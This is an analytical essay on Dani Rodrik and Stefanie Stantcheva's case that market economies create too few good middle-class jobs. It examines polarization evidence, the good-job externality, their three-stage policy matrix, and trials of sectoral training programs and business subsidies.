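# Dani Rodrik and Stefanie Stantcheva on fixing capitalism's good-jobs problem

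## What a good job is and why markets may create too few

Harvard economists Dani Rodrik and Stefanie Stantcheva argued in 2021 that rich market economies produce too few good jobs for people in the middle of the labor market. They think schools, progressive taxes and social insurance cannot make up for the shortage unless governments also influence how firms hire, invest and innovate.

Rodrik and Stantcheva set out the case in three texts from 2021. *Fixing capitalism's good jobs problem*, an article in the *Oxford Review of Economic Policy*, states it for advanced economies in general. *A Policy Matrix for Inclusive Growth*, a short brief, sorts policies by the stage of the economy at which they act and the income group they target. The longest text is their chapter on inequality and insecurity in *Major Future Economic Challenges*, the report of a French commission led by the economists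 Olivier Blanchard and Jean Tirole. The chapter applies the case to France and adds a survey of the French public. Much of the underlying economics comes from *Building a Good Jobs Economy* (2019), which Rodrik wrote with the legal scholar Charles Sabel. Rodrik's slides for *Shared Prosperity in a Fractured World* (2025), a book on the middle class, climate change and global poverty, still present good jobs as the way to rebuild the middle class.

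### The definition, and what French people said

Rodrik and Stantcheva define a good job as one with middle-class pay, good benefits, reasonable autonomy, economic security and a career ladder. The commission chapter adds safe conditions, access to training and a voice in the workplace, while Rodrik and Sabel include collective bargaining rights and protection against arbitrary dismissal. Good jobs require high productivity, because a worker has to produce enough to cover the wages and benefits, so a government cannot create them simply by decree.

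The thresholds are deliberately open. What counts as middle-class pay depends on the local cost of living, and some people want flexible hours more than full-time work. Rodrik and Sabel call the definition "necessarily slippery" and expect each community to set its own standard and revise it over time.

To find out what the public means by a good job, Rodrik and Stantcheva ran two surveys in August and September 2020, each with a nationally representative sample of around 1,500 French respondents. One covered jobs, inequality and insecurity, and the other covered taxes and education. In reply to an open question about what a good job is, respondents most often mentioned pay, a good atmosphere, good working conditions and time for private and family life. Asked what they would look for in a new job, they also mentioned autonomy, career progression, safety, and good relations with colleagues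 and the boss. These answers match Rodrik and Stantcheva's own definition fairly well. The main differences are that the Oxford article's list omits colleagues and family time but includes benefits, which were not among the most common replies. French residents get much of their health coverage and pensions through public systems, which may be why few respondents mentioned benefits.

Only half of the respondents believed their area had good jobs. Fifty-seven percent named outsourcing and globalization as the major cause of the shortage, and 28 percent named technology. Between 60 and 70 percent wanted the government to intervene, for instance by subsidizing continuous training or giving firms incentives to create quality jobs. According to the chapter for Blanchard and colleagues, around 60 percent thought the government should put good jobs first even if that meant fewer jobs overall.

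That last figure is good evidence that people care about the quality of work. It is much weaker evidence that accepting fewer jobs in exchange for better ones is worthwhile, because people with secure jobs lose little when firms create fewer. The chapter says newcomers have trouble finding work where minimum wages and labor rules set a floor on pay and conditions, as in France. Unemployment among 15-to-24-year-olds there was almost 20 percent in 2019, against about 15 percent in the EU. Rodrik and Stantcheva do not recommend this trade. They hope to avoid it by raising productivity in ordinary firms, so that jobs can improve without becoming scarcer.

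### The argument, and its first step

Rodrik and Stantcheva's case for government action starts with technology and globalization, which are removing jobs from the middle of the labor market. Where those jobs disappear, families and politics suffer, and productive methods spread more slowly. A firm deciding whom to hire or what to automate does not bear these harms, so it creates fewer good jobs than society would want. Better training does not help if there are too few good jobs to train for. Government therefore has reason to act on the supply of jobs as well as the supply of skills.

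The disappearance of middle-skill jobs is usually called labor market polarization. Their share falls while the shares of high-skill and low-skill jobs rise. The United States followed this pattern for a long time. Rodrik (2022), in *An Industrial Policy for Good Jobs*, used census data for 1980 to 2019 to show that the share of medium-pay jobs fell relative to higher- and lower-paid jobs.

Using more recent data, Deming, Ong and Summers (2025), in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market*, found that job polarization in the United States was strong from 2000 to 2010, milder until 2016, and absent after that. Between 2016 and 2022, low-skill and middle-skill jobs each fell by about 2 percentage points as a share of total employment, while high-skill jobs rose by slightly more than 4. Growth in low-paid services such as cleaning and food preparation had already stalled in the early 2010s.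 They attribute this mainly to rising wages at the bottom and a tighter labor market. Their data series end between 2022 and 2024, too early to show the effects of the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

Europe has followed the same pattern. In *Structural change in EU labour markets* (2025), Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, describes a shift from lopsided polarization in 1995–2008 to upgrading, meaning growth concentrated in well-paid work, in 2011–2024. The best-paid fifth of jobs accounted for all net employment growth between 2019 and 2024. Researchers disagree somewhat about whether this means polarization is over. Otoiu, Titan and colleagues (2025), in *Job polarisation and upgrading*, find that polarization and upgrading often occur together in Europe.

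France never fitted the American pattern closely, as the commission chapter makes clear. In an analysis included in the chapter, France Stratégie, a government policy institute, ranked occupations by pay and tracked them from 1996 to 2017. Medium-paid occupations' share of employment fell by almost 6 percentage points and the best-paid occupations' share rose by almost 4, but the lowest-paid occupations' share rose by only 0.2. Earlier claims that France was among the most polarized countries in the EU were due in large part to breaks in the occupational statistics.

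So the middle is still shrinking, but the bottom has largely stopped growing. How much this matters for the argument depends on which jobs people moved into instead. *Urban Elevators and the Geography of Labor Market Polarization* (Cerina, Dienesch and colleagues, 2026) followed French workers through administrative records from 1984 to 2021. Moves up into abstract work (roughly, professional and managerial jobs), rather than down into manual services, absorbed the decline in routine jobs. Staying in a large city raised the rate of these upward moves by about 40 percent, for workers with and without a college education. An earlier version of the study, *The Anatomy of Polarization* (2026), traced polarization after 1994 mostly to a collapse in entry into routine jobs, and found that manual work grew mainly by taking in entrants.

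The losers are therefore less often mid-career clerks or machinists than young people and returning workers who would once have started in such jobs and now start in worse ones. Cerina and colleagues also found that moves up from routine to abstract work were twice as common in large cities as in small ones. The problem is real, but narrower than the general failure to sustain a middle class that Rodrik and Stantcheva describe.

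### Does the loss of good jobs cause the harm?

The best evidence on families comes from American towns that lost factory work to Chinese imports. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson found that in the communities most exposed to those imports, more young men were neither working nor studying, more men died from drug and alcohol abuse, HIV/AIDS and homicide, and more children lived in poverty. This is stronger evidence than a simple correlation between joblessness and social trouble, because a town's exposure depended on what its factories already made. Other work that Rodrik and Stantcheva cite is more descriptive. Anne Case and Angus Deaton's account of "deaths of despair" covers years in which opioids also spread widely, so the effects of job loss and opioids are hard to separate.

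The political findings are similar. In the United States, districts with sharper increases in Chinese competition became less likely to elect moderate legislators. In Sweden, reforms after 2006 widened the income gap between people with steady jobs and everyone else, and the anti-immigrant Sweden Democrats gained most where the gap was largest. There was no such relationship between the party's gains and exposure to immigrants. According to one much-quoted calculation, Donald Trump would have lost the 2016 election if Chinese import penetration had grown half as fast. That result deserves more caution because it extrapolates from local effects to a very close national race.

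These studies are good evidence that a sudden, concentrated loss of jobs does lasting damage. They are less informative about a slow decline in which firms hire fewer beginners, which is the pattern in the French records. It is also hard to tell from them whether the harm comes from losing a good job or from losing any job. If joblessness does most of the harm, creating plenty of mediocre jobs would prevent most of it.

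The claim about productivity is the weakest of the three. In the Oxford article, Rodrik and Stantcheva argue that the disappearance of middle-skill jobs slows the spread of innovation from leading firms to the rest of the economy. In the commission chapter, they argue the reverse, that good jobs are scarce because good technologies stay in a few firms. Both could be true, but only the Oxford article's version makes slow growth a result of having too few good jobs. The European record gives that version little support, since Eurofound reports that productivity growth in the EU has slowed steadily since 1995 even as employment moved into better-paid work.

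### The good-job externality

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The standard examples are pollution, which is a cost, and knowledge that spreads from one firm's research to other firms, which is a benefit. The good-job externality is the benefit of a good job to people other than the employer and the worker, which the employer therefore ignores. In *The Post-Pandemic Social Contract*, Rodrik and Stantcheva (2020) write that when a company automates a production line or moves work abroad, the local community suffers long-term damage that managers and shareholders have no reason to take into account.

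The chapter for Blanchard and colleagues distinguishes between the cost of labor to an employer and its cost to society. The employer's cost is the wage. Society's cost is whatever the worker would have produced otherwise, less any wider benefit the job brings to the community. Suppose a good job would cost a firm $40,000 a year and add $38,000 to its output, so the firm does not create it. The woman who would have taken it stays in a job where she produces $25,000, and her neighbors miss out on $5,000 worth of benefits such as less crime. Had the firm created the job, society would have given up $25,000 and gained $43,000 in output and community benefits.

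Most of that gain would have gone to the worker as higher pay. In principle, she and the firm could have settled on $38,000 and created the job without any help, unless a wage floor or collective agreement prevented it. But neither of them has any reason to consider the $5,000, so strictly speaking, only that part is the good-job externality.

Now suppose she could easily get an equally good job nearby, where she would produce $40,000 and her neighbors would gain the same $5,000. Creating the job at the original firm would then leave society $2,000 worse off, and subsidizing it would be a waste. This is the most important objection to the argument, and I think it is partly right, because the externality disappears where workers soon find equally good work.

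The commission chapter reports that unemployment rates across French employment areas in 2019 were 90 percent correlated with those of 2003, so largely the same places were struggling 16 years later. The American towns exposed to Chinese imports also saw long-term damage. The externality from good jobs therefore looks strong in some regions and weak or absent in others, which favors targeted measures over a general subsidy for good jobs. Even targeted measures do not help the country as a whole if they only move an employer from one depressed town to an equally depressed one.

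Nobody has measured how large the externality is. The nearest figure, cited by Rodrik and Sabel, comes from Benjamin Austin and colleagues, who estimate the external costs of a low-income worker being out of work at 0.21 to 0.36 times the wage. This includes costs to public finances and the family, and the tendency of joblessness to spread within a community. Rodrik and Sabel believe the social and political costs are much higher, but they give no number. The estimate also compares having a job with having none, while the argument depends on the difference between good jobs and bad ones.

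### Would better-trained workers solve the problem?

If the number of good jobs is fixed, training only changes who gets them. Rodrik and Stantcheva have some evidence that employers matter as much as skills. A study of 14 OECD countries by Chiara Criscuolo and colleagues attributes around half of the rise in wage inequality since the 1990s to differences in what firms pay similar workers. Someone with the right qualifications can therefore still end up at a firm that pays badly.

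But the number of good jobs is not fixed, since firms create skilled jobs partly because skilled people are available to fill them. Professionals' share of employment doubled from 11 to 22 percent between 1995 and 2023 in the 12 EU countries with data, and Eurofound attributes the shift toward more skilled occupations partly to rising education. This suggests that more schooling can still help. Rodrik and Stantcheva mostly claim only that training is not enough on its own, and that claim holds up, especially for people without degrees in places with few good employers.

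### Can so loose a definition guide policy?

A government that wants more good jobs has to be able to identify them. It cannot do so with most of the statistics above, which sort occupations by pay or skill and don't measure the conditions of each job. According to Eurofound's *European Jobs Monitor*, non-standard employment, such as part-time or temporary work, made up around 30 percent of net new jobs in the best-paid fifth, or 3.5 million of 12.8 million. Some of the people in these jobs will be well paid but insecure. The statistics can also make good jobs look bad. Most European countries class drivers as low-skilled, but labor law and a collective agreement give French drivers some of the most favorable terms in Europe.

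Direct measures of good jobs depend on what one chooses to count. Rodrik lists several, including an OECD database covering earnings, labor market security and the working environment, and a 2020 Gallup survey that scored American jobs on ten dimensions. Gallup found that fewer than half of workers had good jobs, and that even among the lowest-paid fifth, other aspects of a job typically mattered more than pay. A program based only on wages would miss much of what those workers value.

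Without an agreed threshold for a good job, no one can say how many good jobs a country lacks or whether the shortage is growing. This is less of a problem for a local program, which can write a wage, a contract type and a training commitment into its agreement with a firm and change them later. But a loose definition can make it easier for the firm and the agency to settle on a standard the firm would have met anyway, and harder for outsiders to notice.

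## The policy matrix: three stages and three income groups

Rodrik and Stantcheva use a matrix to place their good-jobs strategy among other remedies for inequality. It sorts policies by the stage of the economy at which they act and by whether they target the incomes of the poor, the middle class or the rich. The three stages and three income groups make nine cells. The table follows the version in their brief.

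| | Pre-production | Production stage | Post-production |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bottom incomes** | Early-childhood programs, primary schools, vocational training | Minimum wage, apprenticeships, lower social security contributions for employers, in-work benefits | Earned income tax credit; guaranteed minimum income; benefits for housing, families and children |
| **Middle class** | Adult retraining, public universities | Industrial policy, on-the-job training, occupational licensing, collective bargaining, works councils, trade policy | Unemployment insurance, pensions |
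| **Top incomes** | Inheritance, gift and estate taxes | R&D tax credits, competition policy | Top income tax rates, wealth taxes, corporate taxes |

Pre-production policies change what people bring to the market, such as education, wealth or social connections. Production-stage policies directly shape firms' decisions on employment, investment and innovation. Post-production policies redistribute income or wealth after people have earned it.

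A policy's cell shows which income group it affects and at which stage, but not whether it makes incomes more equal. The brief's examples for the middle cell include both American tariffs on Chinese goods and European free-trade agreements. Its examples for the top row include Sweden's abolition of inheritance tax and Hungary's flat income tax.

### From two stages to three

The columns refine a distinction that Jacob Hacker, a political scientist at Yale, made popular in 2011. Redistribution uses taxes and benefits to change incomes after markets have set them. Pre-distribution changes the incomes people earn in markets, so that less redistribution is necessary.

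Ed Miliband, then leader of Britain's Labour Party, took up pre-distribution in 2012, and his version shows why two categories may be too few. He spoke of a higher-skill, higher-wage economy and said pre-distribution had something to offer people who worked in call centers, supermarkets and old people's homes. O'Neill and Williamson (2012), in *The Promise of Predistribution*, replied that training might help some of those workers into better jobs, but society would still need people to do the jobs they left. Improving those jobs means changing what employers do. Schooling and labor law both count as pre-distribution, so a government could say it was pursuing pre-distribution while only paying for courses.

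Rodrik and Stantcheva therefore split pre-distribution into policies that change workers and policies that change firms. The split is slightly older than their joint work. In *In the age of inequality, there is a need for sensible solutions* (2019), Rodrik sorted proposals from a conference he and Olivier Blanchard had organized by the three stages. The full matrix first appeared in Blanchard and Rodrik's introduction to a book on combating inequality.

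The split also shows a gap in the evidence. *The Predistribution Solution* (Vogel and Malhotra, 2025) cites a study by Thomas Blanchet, Lucas Chancel and Amory Gethin that compares the United States with 26 European countries between 1980 and 2017. They found that inequality grew much more in the United States and that pre-distribution explained the difference. The United States redistributed a larger share of national income to lower-income groups than any of the European countries. But they could not separate the effects of spending on schools and health from those of labor and financial regulation with their data. Their study is a good reason to act before taxes and benefits, but it does not show that acting on firms works better than acting on workers, which is the comparison Rodrik and Stantcheva need.

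### Which cells governments use

According to Rodrik and Stantcheva, the traditional welfare state works largely in the first and third columns. It pays for schooling before people start work, then insures them against unemployment, illness and disability. The chapter for Blanchard and colleagues lists the minimum wage, collective bargaining rules and labor protections as exceptions. Governments usually treat competition, investment and research as a separate matter of productivity and growth. That division makes sense if anyone with an adequate education can find a good job, but less so if good jobs are disappearing.

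Rodrik and Stantcheva complained in 2021 that the American debate dealt almost exclusively with poverty at the bottom and the concentration of income at the very top, and so largely neglected the middle row of the matrix. This was an exaggeration, because the tariffs on Chinese goods, which they themselves put in the middle cell, were one of the most disputed American policies of the preceding years.

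Governments elsewhere also have policies in the middle cell. One of the brief's examples is the small-business arm of Germany's public investment bank, which provided €17.2 billion in funding in 2018. Rodrik and Stantcheva argue that existing policies neglect good jobs. In the commission chapter, they write that industrial policies in France and other EU countries focus on advanced technology and global competitiveness, while training programs run separately from firms' investment decisions. Part of the good-jobs program would therefore be to redirect money that governments already spend in the middle cell, mostly for other purposes.

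### The French proposals in the matrix

Rodrik and Stantcheva's proposals for France cover all three columns. At the pre-production stage, they want better schooling for poor children from an early age, a more attractive teaching profession, more autonomy for schools and stronger vocational tracks. They place these measures in both the bottom and middle rows.

Their other pre-production proposal, in the top row, is to tax heirs on everything they receive over a lifetime. The French system they describe excludes transfers more than 15 years old and treats each donor separately. Someone who receives €200,000 from each parent therefore pays a lower rate than someone who receives €400,000 from one parent. Only Ireland had adopted such a tax, with a rate of 33 percent and a tax-free threshold of €335,000 for transfers from parents to children. Rodrik and Stantcheva recommend studying the reform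 further before France adopts it, because nobody has reliable estimates of its effects.

The middle cell contains four proposals. The public employment service would work more closely with employers when it trains and places workers. Regional business bureaus would help firms become more productive while creating good jobs. Innovation policy would favor technologies that make workers more employable, and trade policy would include a procedure against imports produced under exploitative conditions.

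At the post-production stage, Rodrik and Stantcheva aim to "tax better," not more. Countries now automatically exchange information about residents' financial accounts, which makes it harder to hide capital abroad. France could use this information to close loopholes and tax capital more effectively. They also want the EU to coordinate taxes on mobile high earners, and they support the OECD's effort to stop multinationals from shifting profits. These proposals go in the top row. Better monitoring of public spending goes in the middle row, although it has no obvious connection to the middle class.

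Other policies also fit the rows less neatly than the columns. Many people who use an employment service are poor, but Rodrik and Stantcheva list job placement under the middle class. The row seems to reflect the job they hope a worker will get rather than her starting income.

Three cells contain no proposals: the production stage for bottom and top incomes, and the post-production stage for bottom incomes. France already has policies in all three, including a minimum wage, EU competition rules and a guaranteed minimum income. The cells may be empty only because Rodrik and Stantcheva had nothing new to suggest.

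### Hard cases

In their brief's list of examples, Stantcheva and Rodrik put the earned income tax credit, a payment through the American tax system to people in low-paid work, at the production stage, but in its summary table they put it at the post-production stage. The table also lists "in-work benefits" at the production stage, although the tax credit is an in-work benefit. Corporate taxation, too, appears at production in one place and post-production in the other.

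The confusion is understandable, because a payment to a worker can affect an employer. Suppose a worker will accept a job for $12 an hour, and the government contributes $2 an hour. If the money goes to the employer, the firm pays her $12 at a net cost of $10. If it goes to the worker, the firm can pay her $10 and she still gets $12. When wages can adjust freely, the two subsidies encourage hiring equally.

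With a minimum wage of $12, it matters whether a wage subsidy goes to the employer or the worker. The firm has to pay the worker $12 either way, so only a subsidy paid to the employer makes hiring cheaper. A country with a high minimum wage, such as France, therefore has a practical reason to care who legally receives the subsidy.

The matrix could classify policies by their form or by their effects. Vogel and Malhotra point out that policies often have effects at more than one stage. Progressive taxes redistribute income, but can also strengthen low-paid workers' bargaining position with employers. Childcare subsidies transfer money to parents and make it easier for them to train or take a job. If any effect on a stage were enough to place a policy there, most policies would belong in several columns and the matrix would be of little use.

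A more workable rule is to classify each tax or payment by what triggers it. The earned income tax credit depends on what a person has earned, so it is a post-production policy. A wage subsidy to employers depends on hiring, so it belongs at the production stage. A tax on profits comes after production, but rules that let a firm deduct the cost of new machines reward a particular investment, so they belong at the production stage. This is why the French plan can list capital taxation in the third column while the innovation proposals in its second column call for a review of tax incentives to automate.

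A robot tax is a production-stage policy under this rule, because a firm pays it when it automates. Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested such a tax almost a decade ago. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) recounts that he wanted it to slow automation and raise money that could help workers retrain. The retraining would be a pre-production policy. The two aims conflict, because the more automation the tax prevents, the less money it raises.

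Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work or income, is harder to classify. Rodrik and Stantcheva put it at the pre-production stage, next to health and education. That is defensible because people can count on the money before they decide what work to do, whereas a guaranteed minimum income goes only to people whose incomes have turned out to be low. But if an income tax pays for the basic income, the tax is a post-production policy. A single grant to every 18-year-old, which the French chapter suggests as a possible use for inheritance tax revenue, fits the pre-production stage more easily.

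An inheritance tax takes wealth that parents have already accumulated, but it also changes what children start out with. In the survey for the French report, close to 80 percent of respondents thought it unfair to tax the estates of parents who had worked hard to save for their children. Yet 85 percent thought it unfair that children of wealthy families had access to better amenities. When forced to choose, 52 percent preferred to let wealthy parents pass on everything tax-free. Rodrik and Stantcheva place the tax in their matrix according to its effect on children. This view dates back at least to 1964, when the economist James Meade proposed combining heavy taxes on inheritances and gifts with a capital stake for every citizen.

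At least one entry in the Oxford article's version of the matrix fits badly under any rule. Rodrik and Stantcheva list macroeconomic policy for full employment as post-production, but low interest rates and government spending lead firms to hire and invest rather than redistribute income that people have already earned.

Sorting policies by what triggers them does not show how large their effects are. A tax credit in the third column may change hiring far more than a small business program in the second.

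### Sorting by purpose instead

Brookings, a Washington think tank, sorts responses to AI's effects on work by purpose. Brakes slow the automation of jobs, as Illinois did when it banned using AI in place of community college faculty. Steers influence the choices of employers and workers, for instance by encouraging young people to go into nursing or the building trades. Buffers reduce the harm from lost work, as unemployment insurance does. Shifts are deeper changes, such as a shorter work week or a public fund that gives everyone a share of the wealth from AI.

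Brookings separates policies that slow automation (brakes) from those that redirect it (steers), while the matrix places both in the production stage when they are aimed at employers. The distinction is useful for AI, where a government might want one without the other. But the matrix also sorts policies by income group, whereas the Brookings categories don't show whether a policy would mainly help a cashier or a lawyer. Retraining is a pre-production policy in the matrix and a buffer in the Brookings scheme. Brookings warns, much as Rodrik and Stantcheva do, that training alone does not directly produce good jobs.

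Some policies are also hard to classify under the Brookings scheme. Brookings counts New York bills that would tax companies for replacing workers, or deny those companies subsidies, as steers. But Gates wanted his robot tax to slow automation and buy time, which fits Brookings's definition of a brake. The bills also show that American politicians are now considering production-stage policies in response to AI. According to Brookings, AI's effects on work were barely on the policy agenda before 2026.

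### Why favor the middle cell?

Stantcheva and Rodrik call the matrix an organizing framework and say it does not by itself determine the right policies. Their case for the middle cell in the Oxford article depends on further premises. One is that the shortage of good middle-class jobs is structural and will not pass with the next recovery. Another is that firms will not create enough of these jobs even when workers have the right skills.

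An economist could accept both premises and still prefer to let markets run and redistribute the proceeds. The LPE Project's *After Neoliberalism Predistribution and the Law and Economics of Income Inequality* describes a well-known theorem behind this preference. If a government can use transfers that do not affect anyone's behavior, it can reach any efficient outcome, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. It can then use one set of policies to make the economy efficient and another to divide the income.

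The good-job externality is a better reason to prefer the production stage than the fact that real taxes influence behavior, since minimum wages and business subsidies influence it too. The theorem assumes that firms and workers take all the relevant costs and benefits into account. If a firm ignores what a good job does for the neighborhood, a transfer can compensate the worker who did not get the job, but it does not restore what the neighbors lost. The case for the middle column therefore depends on how strong the evidence for the externality is.

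The middle row needs a separate defense, and Rodrik's is mainly political. He observed in 2019 that France had seen the yellow-vest protests and large gains for the far right although its income inequality had not increased much. Chile's protests came after inequality had fallen significantly over two decades. He thought the discontent came from people in the middle who had lost good, stable jobs. These examples show that overall inequality is a poor guide to unrest, but not that more middle-class jobs would have prevented it. Someone who cares most about poverty could accept Rodrik's diagnosis and still choose to spend any additional money on the poor.

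Finally, public agencies have to be able to change what firms do at a reasonable cost. That depends on the design of particular programs.

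## Production-stage policies: training, business support, trade and regulation

In most of the production-stage policies that Rodrik and Stantcheva propose, a public agency gives employers something they need, such as trained workers or technical advice, and the employers create better jobs in return. The evidence is strongest for training, although the studies mostly follow the trainees and provide little information on whether firms changed their behavior.

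### Training people for particular employers

Studies of European job training and job search programs have produced mixed results. Rodrik and Stantcheva are more hopeful about sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in a particular industry. Employers in that industry are involved from the start, help design the courses and may sit on the program's board. Staff also help trainees with practical problems and often stay in touch with them and their employers after the trainees start work.

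Their main example is Project QUEST in San Antonio, which mostly serves Hispanic women. The program supports participants while they study full-time at local community colleges for one to three years, usually for health care jobs such as nursing.

In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) reviewed randomized trials of QUEST and seven other programs, with 6,465 participants in total. Each trial offered places to eligible applicants by lottery, then compared everyone offered a place, including dropouts, with those who lost. In the year after training ended, the people offered places earned 14 to 38 percent more. QUEST's participants earned slightly less than the control group for the first two years, when most were still studying, but 21 percent more in year six and 15 percent more in year eleven.

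One of the trials, WorkAdvance, tested the same model at four organizations in New York City, Tulsa and northeast Ohio. Between 2011 and 2013, the organizations enrolled 2,564 people. Those chosen by lottery got job-readiness classes, occupational training, help finding a job and support once they were working. In the second and third years, the program raised average earnings by $1,965 a year, or 13 percent.

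Better jobs explain most of this gain. The number of quarters in which people had any earnings rose by only 5 percent, but the share working in the industry they had trained for rose from 21 to 45 percent. Two providers initially placed many people in jobs before training them, then largely stopped because the results were poor. This suggests that the training itself matters, although the difference between their earlier and later participants could be due to chance.

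The four providers had very different results. Per Scholas, which trains people in the Bronx for information technology jobs, raised earnings by $4,877 a year, or 31 percent. The gains in Tulsa and Ohio were $870 and $1,532, too small to rule out chance. St. Nick's Alliance in Brooklyn had essentially no effect on earnings. It did move people into its target jobs in pest control and environmental cleanup, but those industries paid about the same as the ones its trainees would otherwise have worked in.

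The longest follow-up of Per Scholas is less encouraging than the early results. Arnold Ventures' *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) reports earnings gains of 14 percent in year seven and 15 percent in year eight, but only 6 and 5 percent in years nine and ten, neither statistically significant. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that paid for the long-term follow-ups, notes that the decline could be due to chance. The trainees' earnings kept rising, but the control group's rose faster. Still, the trainees earned about $42,000 more than the control group over the ten years, and the program cost less than $6,000 per person in 2013 dollars.

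Year Up, a one-year program for people aged 18 to 24, has a better record. It combines six months of classes with a six-month internship, often at a large company. According to Arnold Ventures' 2026 summary of a trial in eight cities, participants earned 30 percent more in the seventh year, with no sign that the gain was shrinking. The program costs about $28,000 per person, but employers cover 59 percent of that by paying for interns. That they pay is good evidence that the training is useful to them.

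### Would the gains survive expansion?

Both Per Scholas trials took place in the Bronx, and a trial at its other sites is still under way. Year Up's results across eight cities are a better sign that a good program can work elsewhere. But Katz and colleagues describe three later health care training programs that had not detectably raised earnings after three years. Their participants received little more training than the control groups, and the programs seem to have prepared people for relatively low-paid jobs.

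Successful programs also choose their trainees carefully. Per Scholas looks for applicants who can complete the course but could not easily find a good job without it. Most of the programs require a high school diploma or a minimum level of reading and math, and the application process tends to select motivated people. A national program open to everyone would enroll many people unlike those in the trials.

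A more serious problem for Rodrik and Stantcheva is that trainees may take jobs that would have gone to other applicants. The trials cannot measure this because they only compare people who were offered training with people who were not. Katz and colleagues think displacement is limited, since the programs target growing industries and the people who lose out can probably find comparable work. They also point out that employers provide too little training. A hospital that trains a technician may lose her to a rival that spent nothing on training, so hospitals underinvest in skills that other hospitals can use. A public program that fills this gap can raise total output.

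But displacement depends on the local economy. Bruno Crépon and colleagues varied how many young job seekers in different parts of France received help with their search. Where unemployment was high, much of the benefit came from getting jobs that would otherwise have gone to other job seekers, but there was little sign of this in stronger labor markets. The case for creating good jobs is strongest in struggling regions, where training is also most likely to just change who gets them. Training there needs to be combined with policies that help firms expand.

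### Business support in exchange for jobs

Rodrik and Stantcheva would offer firms services that fit their particular problems, such as management advice, training, infrastructure or help with zoning. In return, a firm would make provisional commitments to create certain numbers of jobs at different pay levels. It might also agree to train existing staff, help local suppliers improve, or put off moving production abroad to see whether higher productivity makes the move unnecessary.

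For France, the chapter for Blanchard and colleagues proposes regional business bureaus that would work alongside the public employment service and cover the same territories. A bureau could help a small manufacturer get a loan from the public investment bank, find a college to train machinists and recruit them through the employment service. Existing agencies would still provide many of these services, and one of them could take on the bureau's role, which would make the reform cheaper. But it is hard to coordinate agencies without authority over them. Rodrik quotes a local development official who complained, "We are at the center of everything, but control nothing."

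No one has tested the full bargain in a randomized trial. The closest evidence comes from ordinary business subsidies, including Britain's Regional Selective Assistance. Firms in struggling areas applied with investment plans, and the government paid up to 35 percent of the cost of those it approved. In *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy* (2019), Chiara Criscuolo and three other economists separated the effect of the subsidies from the government's tendency to pick promising firms by using changes in EU rules about which areas qualified. Raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment in an area by about 10 percent. Only small firms hired more people, although large firms also took the money.

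The study shows that a selective program can create jobs in places that need them, but not that those jobs were good. Criscuolo and her colleagues found no improvement in total factor productivity, a measure of how much firms produce from a given amount of labor and capital. That is a problem for Rodrik and Stantcheva, who expect higher productivity to pay for better wages. They respond that the British program subsidized capital and never directly targeted good jobs. This is a fair reason to try a different design, but it also means the British results don't show that their own design would work.

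Timothy Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute who has studied American business incentives for decades, finds that training, advice and infrastructure can create jobs much more cheaply than tax breaks. Yet American governments spend more than $46 billion a year on business tax incentives and only about $1 billion on tailored training and advisory services, according to Bartik's figures, which Rodrik cites. Bartik would concentrate support on distressed areas and on firms likely to hire.

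Rodrik also cites Cailin Slattery and Owen Zidar, who found that the average subsidy negotiated with an individual firm is $160 million for 1,500 promised jobs, or about $107,000 per job. The cost per additional job is higher if the firm would have created some of them anyway. If it would have created three in four without the subsidy, each additional job would cost about $427,000. Services can waste money in the same way, but they usually cost less, and firms have less reason to request training they don't need than to accept a tax break.

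### Capture and bargaining power

Officials who work closely with firms may start to serve them. Rodrik's example is Solyndra, an American solar company that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a $535 million federal loan guarantee. Its technology could compete only if silicon stayed expensive, and silicon prices were falling steeply before the government approved the guarantee. The company spent heavily on lobbying, and its main private investor was an important fundraiser for President Obama.

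Rodrik replies that a public investor should expect some failures and judge its portfolio as a whole. The same loan program backed Tesla, which repaid its $465 million early. He argues that agencies mainly need to be able to stop supporting firms that fail. Solyndra shows how hard that is, since the warning signs were visible but the administration had staked its reputation on the company. More frequent reviews would not have helped much unless someone was willing to act on them. Rodrik would give worker and community organizations a role in local programs and make local groups compete for federal money. These checks are useful, but a large employer in a depressed town will still have a lot of influence over all of them.

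Another objection is that workers may see little of the productivity gains. A firm whose employees have few other places to work can become more productive and keep most of the gains. Rodrik agrees that his industrial policy must be paired with measures to strengthen workers' bargaining power. Yet none of the four French proposals in the matrix's middle cell would change collective bargaining. The omission matters less in France, where collective agreements cover nearly all employees, than in the United States. A wage commitment in a firm's agreement with the agency can partly make up for weak unions, but only while the agreement lasts.

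Unions can also help run the training. The Wisconsin Regional Training Partnership, an association of employers and unions in Milwaukee, gives worker representatives a central role in designing and managing its courses. It was one of three programs in an earlier trial, all of which raised earnings by 27 to 35 percent in the second year. This shows that a program with union involvement can work well, though not that the involvement caused the gain. Katz and colleagues add that courses should lead to credentials recognized across an industry, because training that suits only one employer can leave workers more dependent on that employer.

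### Why not use fixed rules?

A simple subsidy would avoid much of this negotiation. In the earlier example, a good job was worth $5,000 to the neighbors. If the government knew this, it could pay firms $5,000 for every good job and leave the rest to them. Rodrik accepts that a subsidy would be the best policy if officials knew how large the benefit was and how firms would respond.

If the government doesn't know how firms will respond, a subsidy may produce far too few jobs. Requiring a fixed number of jobs avoids that risk but could impose excessive costs on firms. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that the choice between the two depends on which mistake would be worse. Both approaches require the government to specify in advance what it wants. Rodrik and Stantcheva think this is often impossible with good jobs, because neither a firm nor an agency knows at the start which jobs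 are feasible or what the obstacles are.

They therefore propose iterative regulation, in which government and firms set provisional targets and revise them as they learn. They say regulators already work this way in fields such as water quality, food safety and civil aviation. Rodrik's most detailed example is DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for advanced research. A DARPA program director and a research team agree on precise milestones, which often change as the research progresses. The team reports every quarter, and the agency rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed a milestone but should recover, and red if it is at risk of failing. A red rating leads to more site visits and calls. If the project does not recover, the director sends a warning letter, usually three to six months before ending it.

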